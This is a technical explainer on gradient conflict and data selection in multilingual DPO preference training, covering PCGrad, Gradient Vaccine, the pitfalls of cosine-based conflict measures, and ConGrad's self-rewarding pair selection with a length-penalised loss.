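# Gradient conflict and data selection in multilingual preference training

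## Preference training in several languages and how gradients conflict

Preference training is a late stage in building a large language model. Developers take pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other, and adjust the model to produce the better kind more often. Most research on it has used English, but a model that people use in twenty languages needs preference training in all twenty. The usual recipe mixes the languages in a single training run. All the languages share the same parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes, so an adjustment that improves the model's Korean also changes its German, for better or worse. One line of research tries to tell which by comparing gradients, the vectors that set the direction of each training step, and uses the comparison to decide which data to keep. ConGrad, a method from 2026, does this for multilingual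 preference data.

Training starts from a loss, a number that is low when the model fits the data well. The gradient of the loss is the vector of its derivatives with respect to the parameters, with one entry per parameter for how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. A training step moves the parameters $\theta$ a small distance against the gradient $g$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g,$$

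where $\eta$ is the step size. (Practical optimisers such as AdamW rescale the gradient before using it. The algebra below ignores this, so it describes real training only approximately.)

### The loss on a preference pair

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. The older way to use such pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a separate reward model to them and then trains the language model to earn high rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the same model before preference training. It treats

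$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

as the reward that the model implicitly assigns to a response. The positive constant $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the reference.

Write $m = \hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r)$ for the gap between the two implicit rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, the probability that a judge prefers $y_c$ is $\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The DPO loss on one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability,

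$$\ell = -\log \sigma(m),$$

and the loss on a dataset is the average over its pairs.

The gradient follows from the chain rule. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, and the reference model drops out because its parameters do not move. What remains is

$$\nabla \ell = \underbrace{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}_{\text{weight}}\;\underbrace{\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_r\mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\big]}_{\text{direction}}.$$

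A step against this vector raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. The weight lies between 0 and $\beta$. At the start of training, when the model still equals the reference, $m$ is zero and every pair has weight $\beta/2$. Later the weights differ between pairs. With $\beta = 0.5$, a pair that the model orders correctly with $m = 2$ has a weight of about 0.06, and a pair that it orders wrongly with $m = -2$ has a weight of about 0.44. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

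Because the weight is positive, it can change the length of a pair's gradient but not its direction. Whether the gradient aligns or conflicts with another vector therefore depends only on the bracket. Swapping the pair's labels reverses the sign of the bracket, so the gradient points in exactly the opposite direction.

With several languages there is one such loss per language. Li, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *CONGRAD*, write the joint objective as their plain average,

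$$\mathcal L(\theta) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L} \mathcal L_l(\theta),$$

where $L$ is the set of languages and $\mathcal L_l$ is the DPO loss on the pairs in language $l$. A language with a hundred pairs counts for as much here as one with ten thousand. Nothing in the formula protects any single language, either: the average can fall while one of its terms rises.

### Where the pairs come from

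Human annotation is expensive and has not been done at scale for many languages. In 2026, Li and colleagues still attributed the field's English bias to its scarcity and cost. Developers work around this by translating English datasets, using a strong model to judge responses, or having the model in training generate and score its own responses. Translation leaves artefacts, often called translationese, and many translations of the same pair add little variety.

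The best-documented early example is the 23-language dataset that Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) built for *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*. They machine-translated about 50,000 English prompts into the other 22 languages. For each prompt, they paired a translation of a response that Cohere's Command model had written in English with a response that the more multilingual Command R+ had written directly in the target language. A reward model picked the preferred response. They paired the responses this way to steer the trained model away from translationese, and the translated response lost in 91% of cases.

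That figure means that in 22 of the languages, the direction in the formula above must largely point away from translated text, which it can't do in English because the English responses weren't translated. Some disagreement between the English gradient and the others could therefore come from how the dataset was made rather than from differences in what speakers of the languages prefer.

### What a step in one language does to another

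Let $g_i$ and $g_j$ be the gradients of the losses for languages $i$ and $j$ at the same parameters. Take one step on language $i$ alone, so that the parameters become $\theta - \eta g_i$. A first-order Taylor expansion of the other language's loss gives

$$\mathcal L_j(\theta - \eta g_i) \approx \mathcal L_j(\theta) - \eta\,\langle g_i, g_j\rangle,$$

with an error of order $\eta^2$. The loss of language $j$ changes by minus $\eta$ times the inner product of the two gradients. If the inner product is positive, a small step for $i$ also helps $j$; if it is close to zero, $j$ barely notices a small step. If it is negative, the step that lowers the loss of $i$ raises the loss of $j$, and this is gradient conflict. Cosine similarity, the inner product divided by the lengths of the two vectors, has the same sign and runs from -1 to 1.

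In joint training the step follows the average gradient, and the change in language $j$ becomes

$$-\frac{\eta}{|L|}\Big(\|g_j\|^2 + \sum_{i\neq j}\langle g_i,g_j\rangle\Big).$$

A joint step can lower a language's loss even when its gradient conflicts with another language's, because the squared length of its own gradient always contributes to lowering that loss. In a toy model with two parameters, suppose two languages have gradients $(4,0)$ and $(-1,1)$. Their inner product is -4, and the joint step raises the second language's loss by $\eta$. If the first gradient is shortened to $(1.5,0)$, the cosine similarity is still about -0.7, but the joint step lowers both losses. Cosine similarity alone therefore can't show whether a joint step will raise a language's loss, because the lengths of the gradients also matter.

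Authors differ on which of these quantities to call "conflict". *PiKE* (2025), a paper on mixing training data, uses the term only for a negative inner product between one task's gradient and the gradient of the whole objective. This test is stricter than the pairwise one, because it can be met only if at least one pair of languages has gradients with a negative inner product. Here, "conflict" refers to the pairwise definition.

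### Conflict is not the same as interference

Training a model on other languages can lower its performance in a given language, which is called negative interference, or raise it, which is called positive transfer. Measuring either effect requires comparing finished models. *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models* (Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov, 2020) does this for pretraining, the stage before any preference training. It compares small models trained on a single language with models trained on that language plus English, testing both in the single language. On Russian question answering, the monolingual model scored 63.1 (F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer) and the bilingual one 58.2. Of the six languages paired with English, only Swahili, which had the least text, did better with the bilingual model.

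When they then cut the French data to 100,000 sentences, the bilingual model beat the monolingual one at recognising names in French text, 83.2 to 81.7. With the full data it had lost, 86.5 to 88.0. They attribute the reversal to the monolingual model overfitting a small corpus. If so, the same pair of languages can show interference or transfer depending on how much text each has, regardless of how their gradients interact during training. They measured gradient conflict separately, every ten steps, as the cosine similarity between the gradients of one batch from each language. They found conflicts and concluded that these *potentially* cause the interference.

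A measured conflict between languages may not do lasting harm, and it may have little to do with language. The measurement applies to a small step at one point in training, and later steps can undo the damage. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) compared the gradients of different tasks on one sample with the gradients of different samples on one task, and found a similar degree of conflict in direction, though it notes that the comparison is not direct. By analogy, the gradients of two German batches might conflict about as much as those of a German batch and a Korean batch, in which case a study that reported only the conflict between languages would be misleading.

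Differences in prompts can also distort the measured gradient conflict between languages. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) shows a similar effect in molecular prediction tasks. When two tasks share all their compounds, the similarity of their gradients closely tracks the real relation between the tasks, with a correlation of 0.94 on one dataset. The correlation falls as the tasks share fewer compounds, because the gradients increasingly reflect which molecules are in each task's data. The same problem applies to languages with different prompts, and ConGrad's experiments give each language its own 100 prompts.

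Inferring gradient conflict from interference is no safer. Dang and colleagues trained Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model, with DPO on 50,000 preference pairs. When all the pairs were in English, the trained model's English answers beat the seed model's in 52.0% of comparisons, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. When the 50,000 pairs were spread over 23 languages, the English win rate was 44.5%, and they attributed the drop to negative interference. But this mixture had only about 2,200 English pairs. When they gave every language 10,000 pairs, the English win rate rose to 57.5%, higher than with 50,000 English pairs alone. The shortage of English pairs explains the drop at least as well as interference between languages does, and the drop amounts to 15 answers on a test of 200 prompts. However, RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that scores fresh responses during training, gained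 in English from the same change of mixture (47.5% to 53.0%), which counts against the shortage explanation. DPO may therefore really be more fragile, as Dang and colleagues concluded, but win rates can't show whether the gradients conflicted.

Papers disagree about how gradient conflict relates to negative interference. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) attributes negative interference to conflicting gradients. *PiKE* reports that conflicts are common in vision and in small language models but rare in large-scale language model training, where task gradients tend to be aligned or nearly orthogonal. *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (2022) called the relationship "still poorly understood". That description still seems the fairest, and for preference data in particular, the link is a hypothesis that each method has to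 support with evidence.

### Gains and losses in the same runs

A single multilingual training run can produce both transfer and interference. In the DPO experiment above, spreading the 50,000 pairs over 23 languages lowered the English score by 7.5 points but raised the average win rate over all 23 from 43.3% to 47.0%. RLOO training on five languages gave a win rate of 54.9% on the 18 languages it left out, compared with 46.3% on unseen languages after training on English alone.

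Those results date from 2024 and concern one model. *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) covered nine models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3 families. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt (eight in this study) and learns to favour those that score above the rest of the group. The scores came mainly from a program that checked whether each answer was correct, so the study did not use preference data. Each model was trained on puzzles, arithmetic and logic, in separate runs for each of 11 languages and in another run on all 11 together.

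Transfer between languages was strong on new examples of the training tasks. Averaged over the nine models, training in French raised French accuracy by 25.6 percentage points, and training in Spanish raised it by 24.6. Swahili depended more on its own data, gaining 32.2 points from Swahili training and 20.5 from Telugu, the next best source. Training on all 11 languages raised Swahili accuracy by 20.7 points. Every run lasted 500 steps of 64 prompts, so only about 2,900 of the mixed run's 32,000 prompts were in Swahili. The smaller gain is therefore not clear evidence of heavy interference, and the same confound affects the English DPO result.

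Results were more mixed on tasks outside the training set. After training on Swahili, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 6.6 points in Swahili on a group of tasks with English content, such as ciphers and word sorting, but lost 19.2 points on the same tasks in English. Training on English raised its Swahili score on these tasks by 6.8 points. A single inner product cannot express this asymmetry, because $\langle g_i,g_j\rangle$ equals $\langle g_j,g_i\rangle$. The asymmetry does not contradict that symmetry, since the tests used different tasks from the training and hundreds of steps separated the two measurements. But it shows that a local measure can be far from the result that users see.

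The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost an average of 28.5 points on difficult mathematics across the test languages after training on Telugu, but only 3.9 after training on English. The Telugu-trained model also lost 21.7 points on hard problems in Telugu itself, so harm from one language to another explains only part of the loss. Some of it looks like general forgetting, made worse by the choice of training language. The base version of the same model, which had less to forget, gained about 17 points on these problems.

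Dobler and colleagues ran each configuration with a single random seed and one shared recipe, without a penalty for drifting away from the original model. They say this penalty could have reduced the regressions. DPO includes such a penalty through the reference model and $\beta$, so regressions this large may not occur in preference training. In the 23-language experiments of Dang and colleagues, DPO lowered Aya 23's score on a multilingual test of school mathematics by half a point, though the score started at only 36.6% and had less room to fall.

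## Measuring and removing conflict: the methods from multilingual translation

Comparing finished models shows whether languages interfered, but only after training ends. Gradients are available at every step, and two methods from 2020, PCGrad and Gradient Vaccine, use them to correct training as it runs. PCGrad, which came from robotics and computer vision, removes the conflicting part of each task's gradient. ConGrad later adopted it for choosing data. Gradient Vaccine applied the idea to machine translation, treating each language pair as a task. The Gradient Vaccine paper also measured how the gradients of 25 languages relate to one another.

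### How PCGrad edits a gradient

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, place PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients") between computing the gradients and taking the step. If the gradients of tasks $i$ and $j$ have a negative inner product, PCGrad replaces $g_i$ with

$$g_i - \frac{\langle g_i, g_j\rangle}{\|g_j\|^2}\, g_j .$$

This subtracts the part of $g_i$ that points against $g_j$, which leaves the edited gradient at right angles to $g_j$. If the inner product is zero or positive, $g_i$ is unchanged. The procedure then repeats the comparison between the resulting $g_i$ and each remaining task's gradient, in random order. It does this for every task, always using the original gradients of the other tasks, and the training step follows the sum of the results.

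Suppose language A has the gradient $(3, 0)$ and language B has $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Their inner product is -1.8 and their cosine similarity is -0.6. Their plain sum is $(2.4, 0.8)$, which has an inner product of 7.2 with A's gradient and -0.8 with B's, so a small training step lowers A's loss and raises B's. PCGrad changes A's gradient to $(1.92, 1.44)$ and B's to $(0, 0.8)$. The sum of these is $(1.92, 2.24)$, which has inner products of 5.76 and 0.64 with the original gradients, so a small step lowers both losses. The two inner products add up to 6.4 with or without PCGrad, so the method helps B by exactly as much as it reduces A's improvement.

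For two conflicting gradients at an angle $\phi$, Yu and colleagues show that the PCGrad sum equals

$$\Big(1-\cos\phi\,\tfrac{\|g_B\|}{\|g_A\|}\Big)\,g_A + \Big(1-\cos\phi\,\tfrac{\|g_A\|}{\|g_B\|}\Big)\,g_B .$$

Since $\cos\phi$ is negative, both weights are above 1, and the shorter gradient gets the larger weight. In the example, the weights are 1.2 for A and 2.8 for B. With two languages, PCGrad therefore reweights the gradients in favour of whichever language has the shorter gradient at that step.

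The same algebra gives the exact condition for harm. If B has the shorter gradient, the plain sum raises B's loss only when

$$\cos\phi < -\frac{\|g_B\|}{\|g_A\|}.$$

In the example, the threshold is $-1/3$, and the cosine of -0.6 is below it. If the two gradients are equally long, the threshold is -1, the lowest value a cosine can take. The plain sum then never hurts either language to first order, however strongly the gradients conflict.

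Yu and colleagues write that conflicting gradients "are not detrimental on their own". They hypothesize that conflict is harmful only when the gradients also differ greatly in length and the curvature is high. Curvature matters because when the loss bends sharply upwards, first-order estimates overestimate the dominant task's gain and underestimate the harm to the other task.

### What the theorems assume

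The convergence theorem for PCGrad covers two tasks with convex losses and assumes that the gradient of the summed loss changes by at most a constant $L$ times the distance moved. With a step size of at most $1/L$, PCGrad then reaches either the minimum of the summed loss or a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed, so both projected gradients are zero and training stops. Ordinary gradient descent reaches the minimum under the same assumptions, so the theorem shows that PCGrad is a reasonable procedure but gives no reason to prefer it.

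A second theorem does compare the two, after a single step and without assuming convexity. PCGrad ends with a summed loss no higher than the plain step's if the conflict is strong relative to how similar the lengths are, the curvature is high, and the step size is above a certain threshold. That last condition is odd. By an inequality in the proof, a plain step of that size does not lower the summed loss at all. The theorem therefore describes training whose steps are already too long, and shortening them would be another remedy. (The appendix also treats small steps under milder conflict.)

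With three or more languages the guarantee weakens, because a later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed. Suppose languages A, B and C have gradients $(1,0,0)$, $(-1,2,1)$ and $(-1,-2,1)$. Every pair conflicts, yet some directions help all three, for example $(0.5, 0, 1)$. If PCGrad projects B's gradient first against A's and then against C's, and C's gradient first against A's and then against B's, the second projection brings both back into conflict with A. The sum of the three projected gradients then has an inner product of -0.39 with A's gradient. If B's and C's gradients are both projected against A's last, the inner product is +0.61. If one is projected against A's first and the other last, it is +0.11. With each order equally likely, a step hurts A a quarter of the time and helps it slightly on average, whereas a fixed order could hurt A on every step.

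Yu and colleagues state a convergence result for any number of tasks, but it assumes that the PCGrad sum stays within 60 degrees of the plain sum. Even when that assumption holds, the result covers only the summed loss. In the harmful ordering above, the angle is about 20 degrees and A still gets worse.

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) proposes a rival method, CAGrad, and argues that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes its convergence hard to analyse in general. It also suggests that removing the "conflicting" part of a gradient may not always be right, because random ordering is important in practice. The three-language example supports the first criticism more than the second, since the problem in that example comes from the sequence of projections.

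The case for PCGrad therefore rests on experiments. On 20 image classification tasks, one shared network with PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, against 67.7% for separate networks. On a benchmark of 50 robot manipulation tasks, PCGrad learned about 70%, while standard shared training learned fewer than half. Yu and colleagues suggest that in supervised learning PCGrad works mainly as a regulariser, a constraint that reduces overfitting, so the benefit may not always come from easier optimisation. On three vision tasks trained together, it lowered the training losses at about the same rate as the baseline but did better on held-out data for two of the three. None of these experiments involved several languages.

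### Cosines between languages in a translation model

Wang, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2020) measured gradient similarity across languages in *Gradient Vaccine*. They trained translation models with 375 million parameters on more than 8 billion sentence pairs, covering 25 languages from 10 language families or branches. One model translated from all the languages into English and another from English into all of them. Every 1,000 steps, they computed a gradient for each language pair and the cosine similarity between every two of these gradients. They computed the gradients on 3,000 sentences with the same meaning in all 25 languages, which removes the confound of using different prompts for different languages.

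Gradient cosine similarities tracked language families. Slavic languages formed a cluster inside a larger European one, with West Slavic languages the most similar to Western European languages, followed by South Slavic and then East Slavic. Gradients were less similar when the model translated out of English, which requires it to produce 25 languages instead of one. In that direction, Nepali's gradients conflicted with those of most languages outside its family. The sentences had the same meaning in every language, so differences in content can't explain those conflicts.

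To relate the cosines to quality, Wang and colleagues trained models that each translated English into French and one other language. French translation was better when the other language's gradients were more similar to those for French. They read this as evidence that dissimilar gradients cause interference. But similarity between the languages themselves could also explain the correlation. Spanish, unlike Hindi, shares vocabulary and word order with French, and this shared structure could raise both the cosine and the quality without either causing the other.

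The cosines also changed during training, but not in the same way throughout the model. In the first layer of the decoder (the half of the model that produces the translation), the French and Hindi gradients went from agreement to conflict. In the first layer of the encoder, which processes the source sentence, they began in conflict and came to agree.

### Raising the target above zero

PCGrad does nothing when two gradients agree, and in these translation models many language pairs had positive cosines throughout. A cosine of 0.1 might still be low for French and Spanish. Gradient Vaccine, or GradVac, therefore gives each pair of languages its own target cosine. When the current cosine $\phi_{ij}$ is below the target $\phi^T_{ij}$, it adds some of language $j$'s gradient to language $i$'s:

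$$g_i' = g_i + \frac{\|g_i\|\left(\phi^T_{ij}\sqrt{1-\phi_{ij}^2} - \phi_{ij}\sqrt{1-(\phi^T_{ij})^2}\right)}{\|g_j\|\sqrt{1-(\phi^T_{ij})^2}}\; g_j .$$

The coefficient is exactly large enough to raise the cosine to the target. With a target of zero, the formula reduces to the PCGrad projection. The formula can also change gradients that already agree. For example, $g_j = (1,0)$ and $g_i = (0.6, 0.8)$ have a cosine of 0.6. With a target of 0.8, the coefficient is about 0.47, and $g_i'$ is about $(1.07, 0.8)$. The edited gradient is a third longer than the original and points closer to the direction of $g_j$.

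The target comes from the pair's own history. It is a moving average that starts at zero and takes in 1% of the newly measured cosine at each step:

$$\hat\phi_{ij} \leftarrow 0.99\,\hat\phi_{ij} + 0.01\,\phi_{ij}.$$

Wang and colleagues keep a separate running average of each language pair's gradient agreement for every layer. GradVac adjusts the gradients whenever a pair's agreement falls below its average. There is no guarantee that this recent level is the right one for a pair such as French and Spanish, and one can equally see the method as damping sudden drops in agreement.

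On a smaller translation task with French, Czech, Hindi and Turkish, GradVac did better than PCGrad. The scores below are BLEU scores averaged over the four languages. BLEU measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model per language pair | 20.53 | 22.03 |
| Plain joint training | 22.48 | 25.61 |
| PCGrad, whole model | 22.65 | 25.79 |
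| PCGrad, layer by layer | 22.87 | 25.93 |
| GradVac, whole model | 23.30 | 25.99 |
| GradVac, layer by layer | 23.89 | 26.34 |

English-to-French translation scored 4.6 points lower with joint training than with a dedicated model. Applying PCGrad to the whole model recovered 0.5 points, and applying GradVac layer by layer recovered 2.0. Both methods left more than half of the loss in place, and Wang and colleagues suspect that limited model capacity explains the remaining loss on languages with plenty of data.

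The evidence that GradVac helps is stronger than the evidence for why it helps. The GradVac results in the table come from editing only the gradients of the low-resource languages, Hindi and Turkish. Editing only the French and Czech gradients gave almost the same score on translation from English, 23.78, and editing all four gave 23.64. If GradVac worked by protecting particular languages from conflicts, the choice of languages should matter more. GradVac also had several settings to tune, while PCGrad has none. In a separate test on recognising names in text in 12 languages, plain joint training scored 82.9, PCGrad 83.1 and GradVac 83.8.

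### Choosing a measure of conflict

Papers summarise gradient conflict in several ways, and the summaries can disagree about the same training run.

The most common measure of conflict is the mean cosine between gradients over all pairs of languages. Its scale depends on the number of languages, because many vectors cannot all point away from one another. For $T$ gradients, the mean pairwise cosine cannot fall below $-1/(T-1)$, which is -1 for two languages, about -0.14 for eight, and about -0.04 for 25. A mean of -0.1 is therefore mild for two languages but close to the worst possible for eight. The mean can also hide conflict between particular pairs of languages or at particular moments in training. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* plots the spread of cosines alongside the mean for eight languages. Starting from Llama-3-8B, the cosines varied widely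 and were often negative. Starting from Qwen3-8B-Base, the mean stayed mostly positive, but sharp conflicts occasionally occurred.

Counting negative pairs reveals conflict that averaging can hide, but it doesn't measure how negative the pairs are. Unrelated vectors in a space with millions of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so their inner product is tiny and is negative about half the time. A share of 50% can therefore mean that the languages' gradients are unrelated. For each layer, the same paper counts the steps on which *at least one* pair conflicts, which inflates the figure further. Eight languages make 28 pairs, and if each pair conflicted on 5% of steps, independently of the others, at least one pair would conflict on 76% of steps.

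In the fine-tuning runs with eight languages, measuring conflict layer by layer showed that it was concentrated in particular layers, often early or late ones. But the inner product over the whole model is the sum of the inner products over its layers, so agreement elsewhere can outweigh a conflict in one layer. In that case, a step on one language still lowers the other's loss. Applying GradVac at a finer granularity also doesn't always improve results. When Wang and colleagues applied it separately to every parameter matrix, the average score for translation out of English fell from 23.89 to 23.52.

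All these measures leave out the lengths of the gradients, but whether a step does harm depends on them. When one gradient is three times as long as the other, the plain sum hurts the language with the shorter gradient only if the cosine is below -0.33. When it is fourteen times as long, the threshold is -0.07. For more than two languages, *PiKE* provides a direct test by comparing each language's gradient with that of the whole objective. This is no harder to compute than the pairwise cosines, and it can be used to check whether a single plain step hurts any of the languages.

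### A DPO run with unequal gradients

A study of DPO on images, rather than languages, shows why the lengths deserve a separate look. In *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, Rao and Rachuri (2026) trained Janus-Pro, a model that answers questions about images and also generates images, on preference pairs for both tasks together. They thought the tasks might pull the shared parameters in opposite directions.

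Before any DPO training, they computed the gradients for image generation and question answering on 200 minibatches of one preference pair each. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, the mean cosine between the two tasks' gradients was -0.0001, with a standard deviation of 0.0029, and 47.5% of the values were negative. The image-generation gradients were about 14 times as long as the question-answering ones. The DPO loss adds up log-probabilities over all tokens, and an image has 576 tokens while an answer has roughly 30 to 100. With equal weights, question answering contributed about 7% of the combined gradient length.

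Rao and Rachuri conclude that imbalance was the main cause of interference, and the training results partly support this. DPO on question answering alone raised the score by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 6. Training on both tasks with equal weights removed the gain (-0.01). PCGrad gave +0.02, as expected when there is almost nothing to project away. But three ways of rebalancing the tasks gave only +0.01 to +0.04, and none of these differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. If unequal gradient lengths were the whole problem, rebalancing should have recovered much more of the 0.26. Noise may also have contributed. DPO on drawing alone barely lowered its own loss, so the drawing task's long gradients seem to have been mostly noise.

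The same imbalance could arise between languages. If the model's tokeniser splits one language into more tokens than another for the same content, its log-probabilities are summed over more tokens, and its gradients may be larger. Cosine similarities between gradients would not show this difference because they measure only direction.

### Noise in single examples

Gradients from single preference pairs are very noisy. Rao and Rachuri checked this by comparing the gradients of consecutive pairs from the same task, and the cosines averaged only +0.04 for question answering and +0.006 for drawing. If cosines are this small within a task, a near-zero cosine between tasks is weak evidence that the tasks are unrelated. Rao and Rachuri respond that the within-task cosines are reliably above zero, while the cosine between the tasks is not.

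We can roughly correct the cosine between tasks for noise by assuming that each pair's gradient is the task's average gradient plus independent noise. The within-task cosine then estimates the share of the squared length that is signal, about 4% for one task and 0.6% for the other. Noise in both gradients multiplies the cosine between tasks by about $\sqrt{0.04 \times 0.006}$, or 0.016. Dividing the measured -0.0001 by this factor gives -0.006, with a margin of about 0.03 from the sampling error in the measured mean, so the conclusion still holds for the larger model. The 1-billion-parameter version had a mean cosine of -0.003, with 79.8% of the values negative, which Rao and Rachuri call mild conflict. If its gradients are as noisy as the larger model's, the same correction gives about -0.19, which is more than mild conflict.

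Averaging over more examples reduces the problem. Under the same assumptions, two batches of question-answering pairs would need about 24 pairs each for their cosine to reach 0.5, and two batches of drawing pairs would need nearly 160 each. A cosine between languages is therefore hard to interpret without the batch size and the cosine between batches in the same language. In the translation work, Wang and colleagues found lower cosines in a model trained with batches a quarter of the size, and they suggest that larger batches better reflect the real relations between languages.

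### The step that Adam takes

The algebra so far leaves out the optimiser's rescaling. Adam and its variant AdamW, the usual optimisers for language models, divide each coordinate of a running average of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's typical size. Yu and colleagues pass the edited gradient to Adam in place of the original. Their appendix proves convergence for two tasks, but with a momentum method that does not rescale the coordinates.

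Rescaling can change the sign of an inner product, and so whether a step does harm. In the example with A and B, PCGrad produces the sum $(1.92, 2.24)$. If Adam's rescaling halves the second coordinate relative to the first, the step follows $(1.92, 1.12)$. Its inner product with B's gradient is -0.26, so B gets worse even though PCGrad has removed the conflict.

Adam can also make the projection pointless. On the first step, its running averages contain only the current gradient, so it divides each coordinate by its absolute value and keeps only the sign. The plain sum $(2.4, 0.8)$ becomes $(1, 1)$, which helps both languages without projection, and the PCGrad sum becomes $(1, 1)$ too. On later steps, the averages include earlier gradients and the two methods can diverge, by an amount that depends on each coordinate's history as well as the angle between the languages' gradients. Wang and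 colleagues trained their translation models with Adam, so their BLEU gains are real under Adam, but the projection formula alone doesn't explain them.

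## How ConGrad selects preference pairs

ConGrad uses PCGrad's projection to choose training data instead of editing the gradient at every step, as PCGrad and GradVac do. Once per training round, it applies PCGrad to each language's average gradient and adds up the results to get a consensus gradient. The model then trains only on the new preference pairs whose gradients are closest in direction to the consensus gradient.

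### How the model makes its own pairs

The model being trained writes the responses that form the pairs and scores them itself. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced this kind of training in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They argued that a separate reward model stays frozen while the language model improves, whereas a model that judges its own responses can become a better judge with each round. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on a few thousand English examples of answering and judging, then ran two rounds of DPO on pairs the model generated, which raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9% to 20.4%. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, and the researchers concluded that the training mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge.

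Li and colleagues start from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama3-8B and Gemma2-2B and run five rounds in ten languages, with 100 prompts per language. In each round, the model writes four responses to every prompt and scores each one with a whole number from 0 to 5. The rubric is nearly the same as Yuan and colleagues' rubric. A response earns one point each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, answering its basic elements usefully, being a well-organised answer from an AI assistant's perspective, and being expert and perfectly tailored. The rubric is in English for every language, and the model writes a short analysis in English before it gives the score. Li and colleagues chose English because the models follow instructions best in it. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring response becomes the rejected one. If the two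 scores are equal, the prompt yields no pair.

Ties are common with a six-point scale. Yuan and colleagues scored each response three times and averaged the scores, which reduces ties, but Li and colleagues do not mention averaging. Their 2025 preprint gives the expected overlap between two random halves of each language's pairs. That overlap is a quarter of the number of pairs, which implies that Llama produced 788 pairs from 1,000 prompts in one round, ranging from 60 in English to 90 in Arabic. After filtering, about 30 English pairs and 45 Arabic pairs would remain.

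Nothing guarantees the scores are right. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for repeated self-rewarding training, but they don't cover scores from a rubric, because the paper's reward is the log-probability that the model assigns to its own response.

### A moving average for each language

In round one, the model trains on all its pairs. Each minibatch, the small group of pairs behind one training step, comes from a single language. The model takes a step against the minibatch gradient $g_l$, and ConGrad uses the same gradient to update a moving average for language $l$:

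$$G_l \leftarrow \gamma\, G_l + (1-\gamma)\, g_l .$$

The average starts at zero, and the decay factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, controls how slowly older gradients fade. Averaging is necessary because the gradients of single pairs are noisy, but these experiments have few minibatches to average over. With 16 pairs per minibatch, the 80 pairs for each language make five minibatches in round one, and the filtered rounds have two or three per language.

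It is unclear whether the average includes gradients from earlier rounds. Li and colleagues describe it as a summary of one round, but their printed algorithm sets it to zero only once, before round one. They do not report $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ were 0.9 and each language had five minibatches in round one and three in round two, about half of an average that carried over would still come from round one at the end of round two.

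### From averages to a consensus

Before the second round of training, ConGrad runs PCGrad on the languages' average gradients to obtain the consensus gradient $g_{\text{pc}}$. For languages A and B from the earlier example, with average gradients $(3,0)$ and $(-0.6,0.8)$, the consensus gradient is $(1.92, 2.24)$.

PCGrad projects only when an inner product is negative, so every projection adds a positive multiple of another language's average. The consensus is therefore always a weighted sum of the averages,

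$$g_{\text{pc}} = \sum_{l\in L} w_l\, G_l, \qquad w_l \ge 1.$$

In the example, the weights are 1.2 for A and 2.8 for B. If no two averages conflict, every weight is 1 and the consensus is their sum. ConGrad then selects pairs that agree with the overall gradient, and languages with long gradients influence it most.

The random order of the projections matters more in ConGrad than in PCGrad's original use. Yu and colleagues draw a new order at every step, so an order that leaves the sum in conflict with one language affects only that step. ConGrad draws one order per round and uses the result to select every pair in that round. Averaging the consensus over several orders would reduce the effect of a bad draw without requiring more gradients.

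### The length-penalised loss

ConGrad trains with a version of the DPO loss that takes length into account. Let $m$ again be the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, and let $\Delta = |y_c| - |y_r|$ be the difference in their lengths, in tokens. The loss on one pair is

$$\ell = -\log\sigma(m + \alpha\Delta),$$

where the positive constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the length penalty. Li and colleagues tried values of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02.

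The extra term comes from *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* by Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024). They found that DPO made a 2.8-billion-parameter model's answers about twice as long as those in the preference data, even though the preferred answers in that data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. In one dialogue dataset, preferred answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected answers averaged 76.

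The length penalty appears with a plus sign because the derivation subtracts $\alpha|y|$ from the reward that training maximises. For the best model under that objective, the gap in true reward between two responses equals $m + \alpha\Delta$. When the chosen response is longer, the length term already accounts for part of the gap, so the model has less left to learn from the pair.

The term changes how strongly each pair counts. When $\alpha = 0.01$ and the model still equals its reference, so that $m = 0$, a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one has a weight of $0.27\beta$. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is $0.73\beta$. Park and colleagues likewise describe the term as an extra learning rate for each example.

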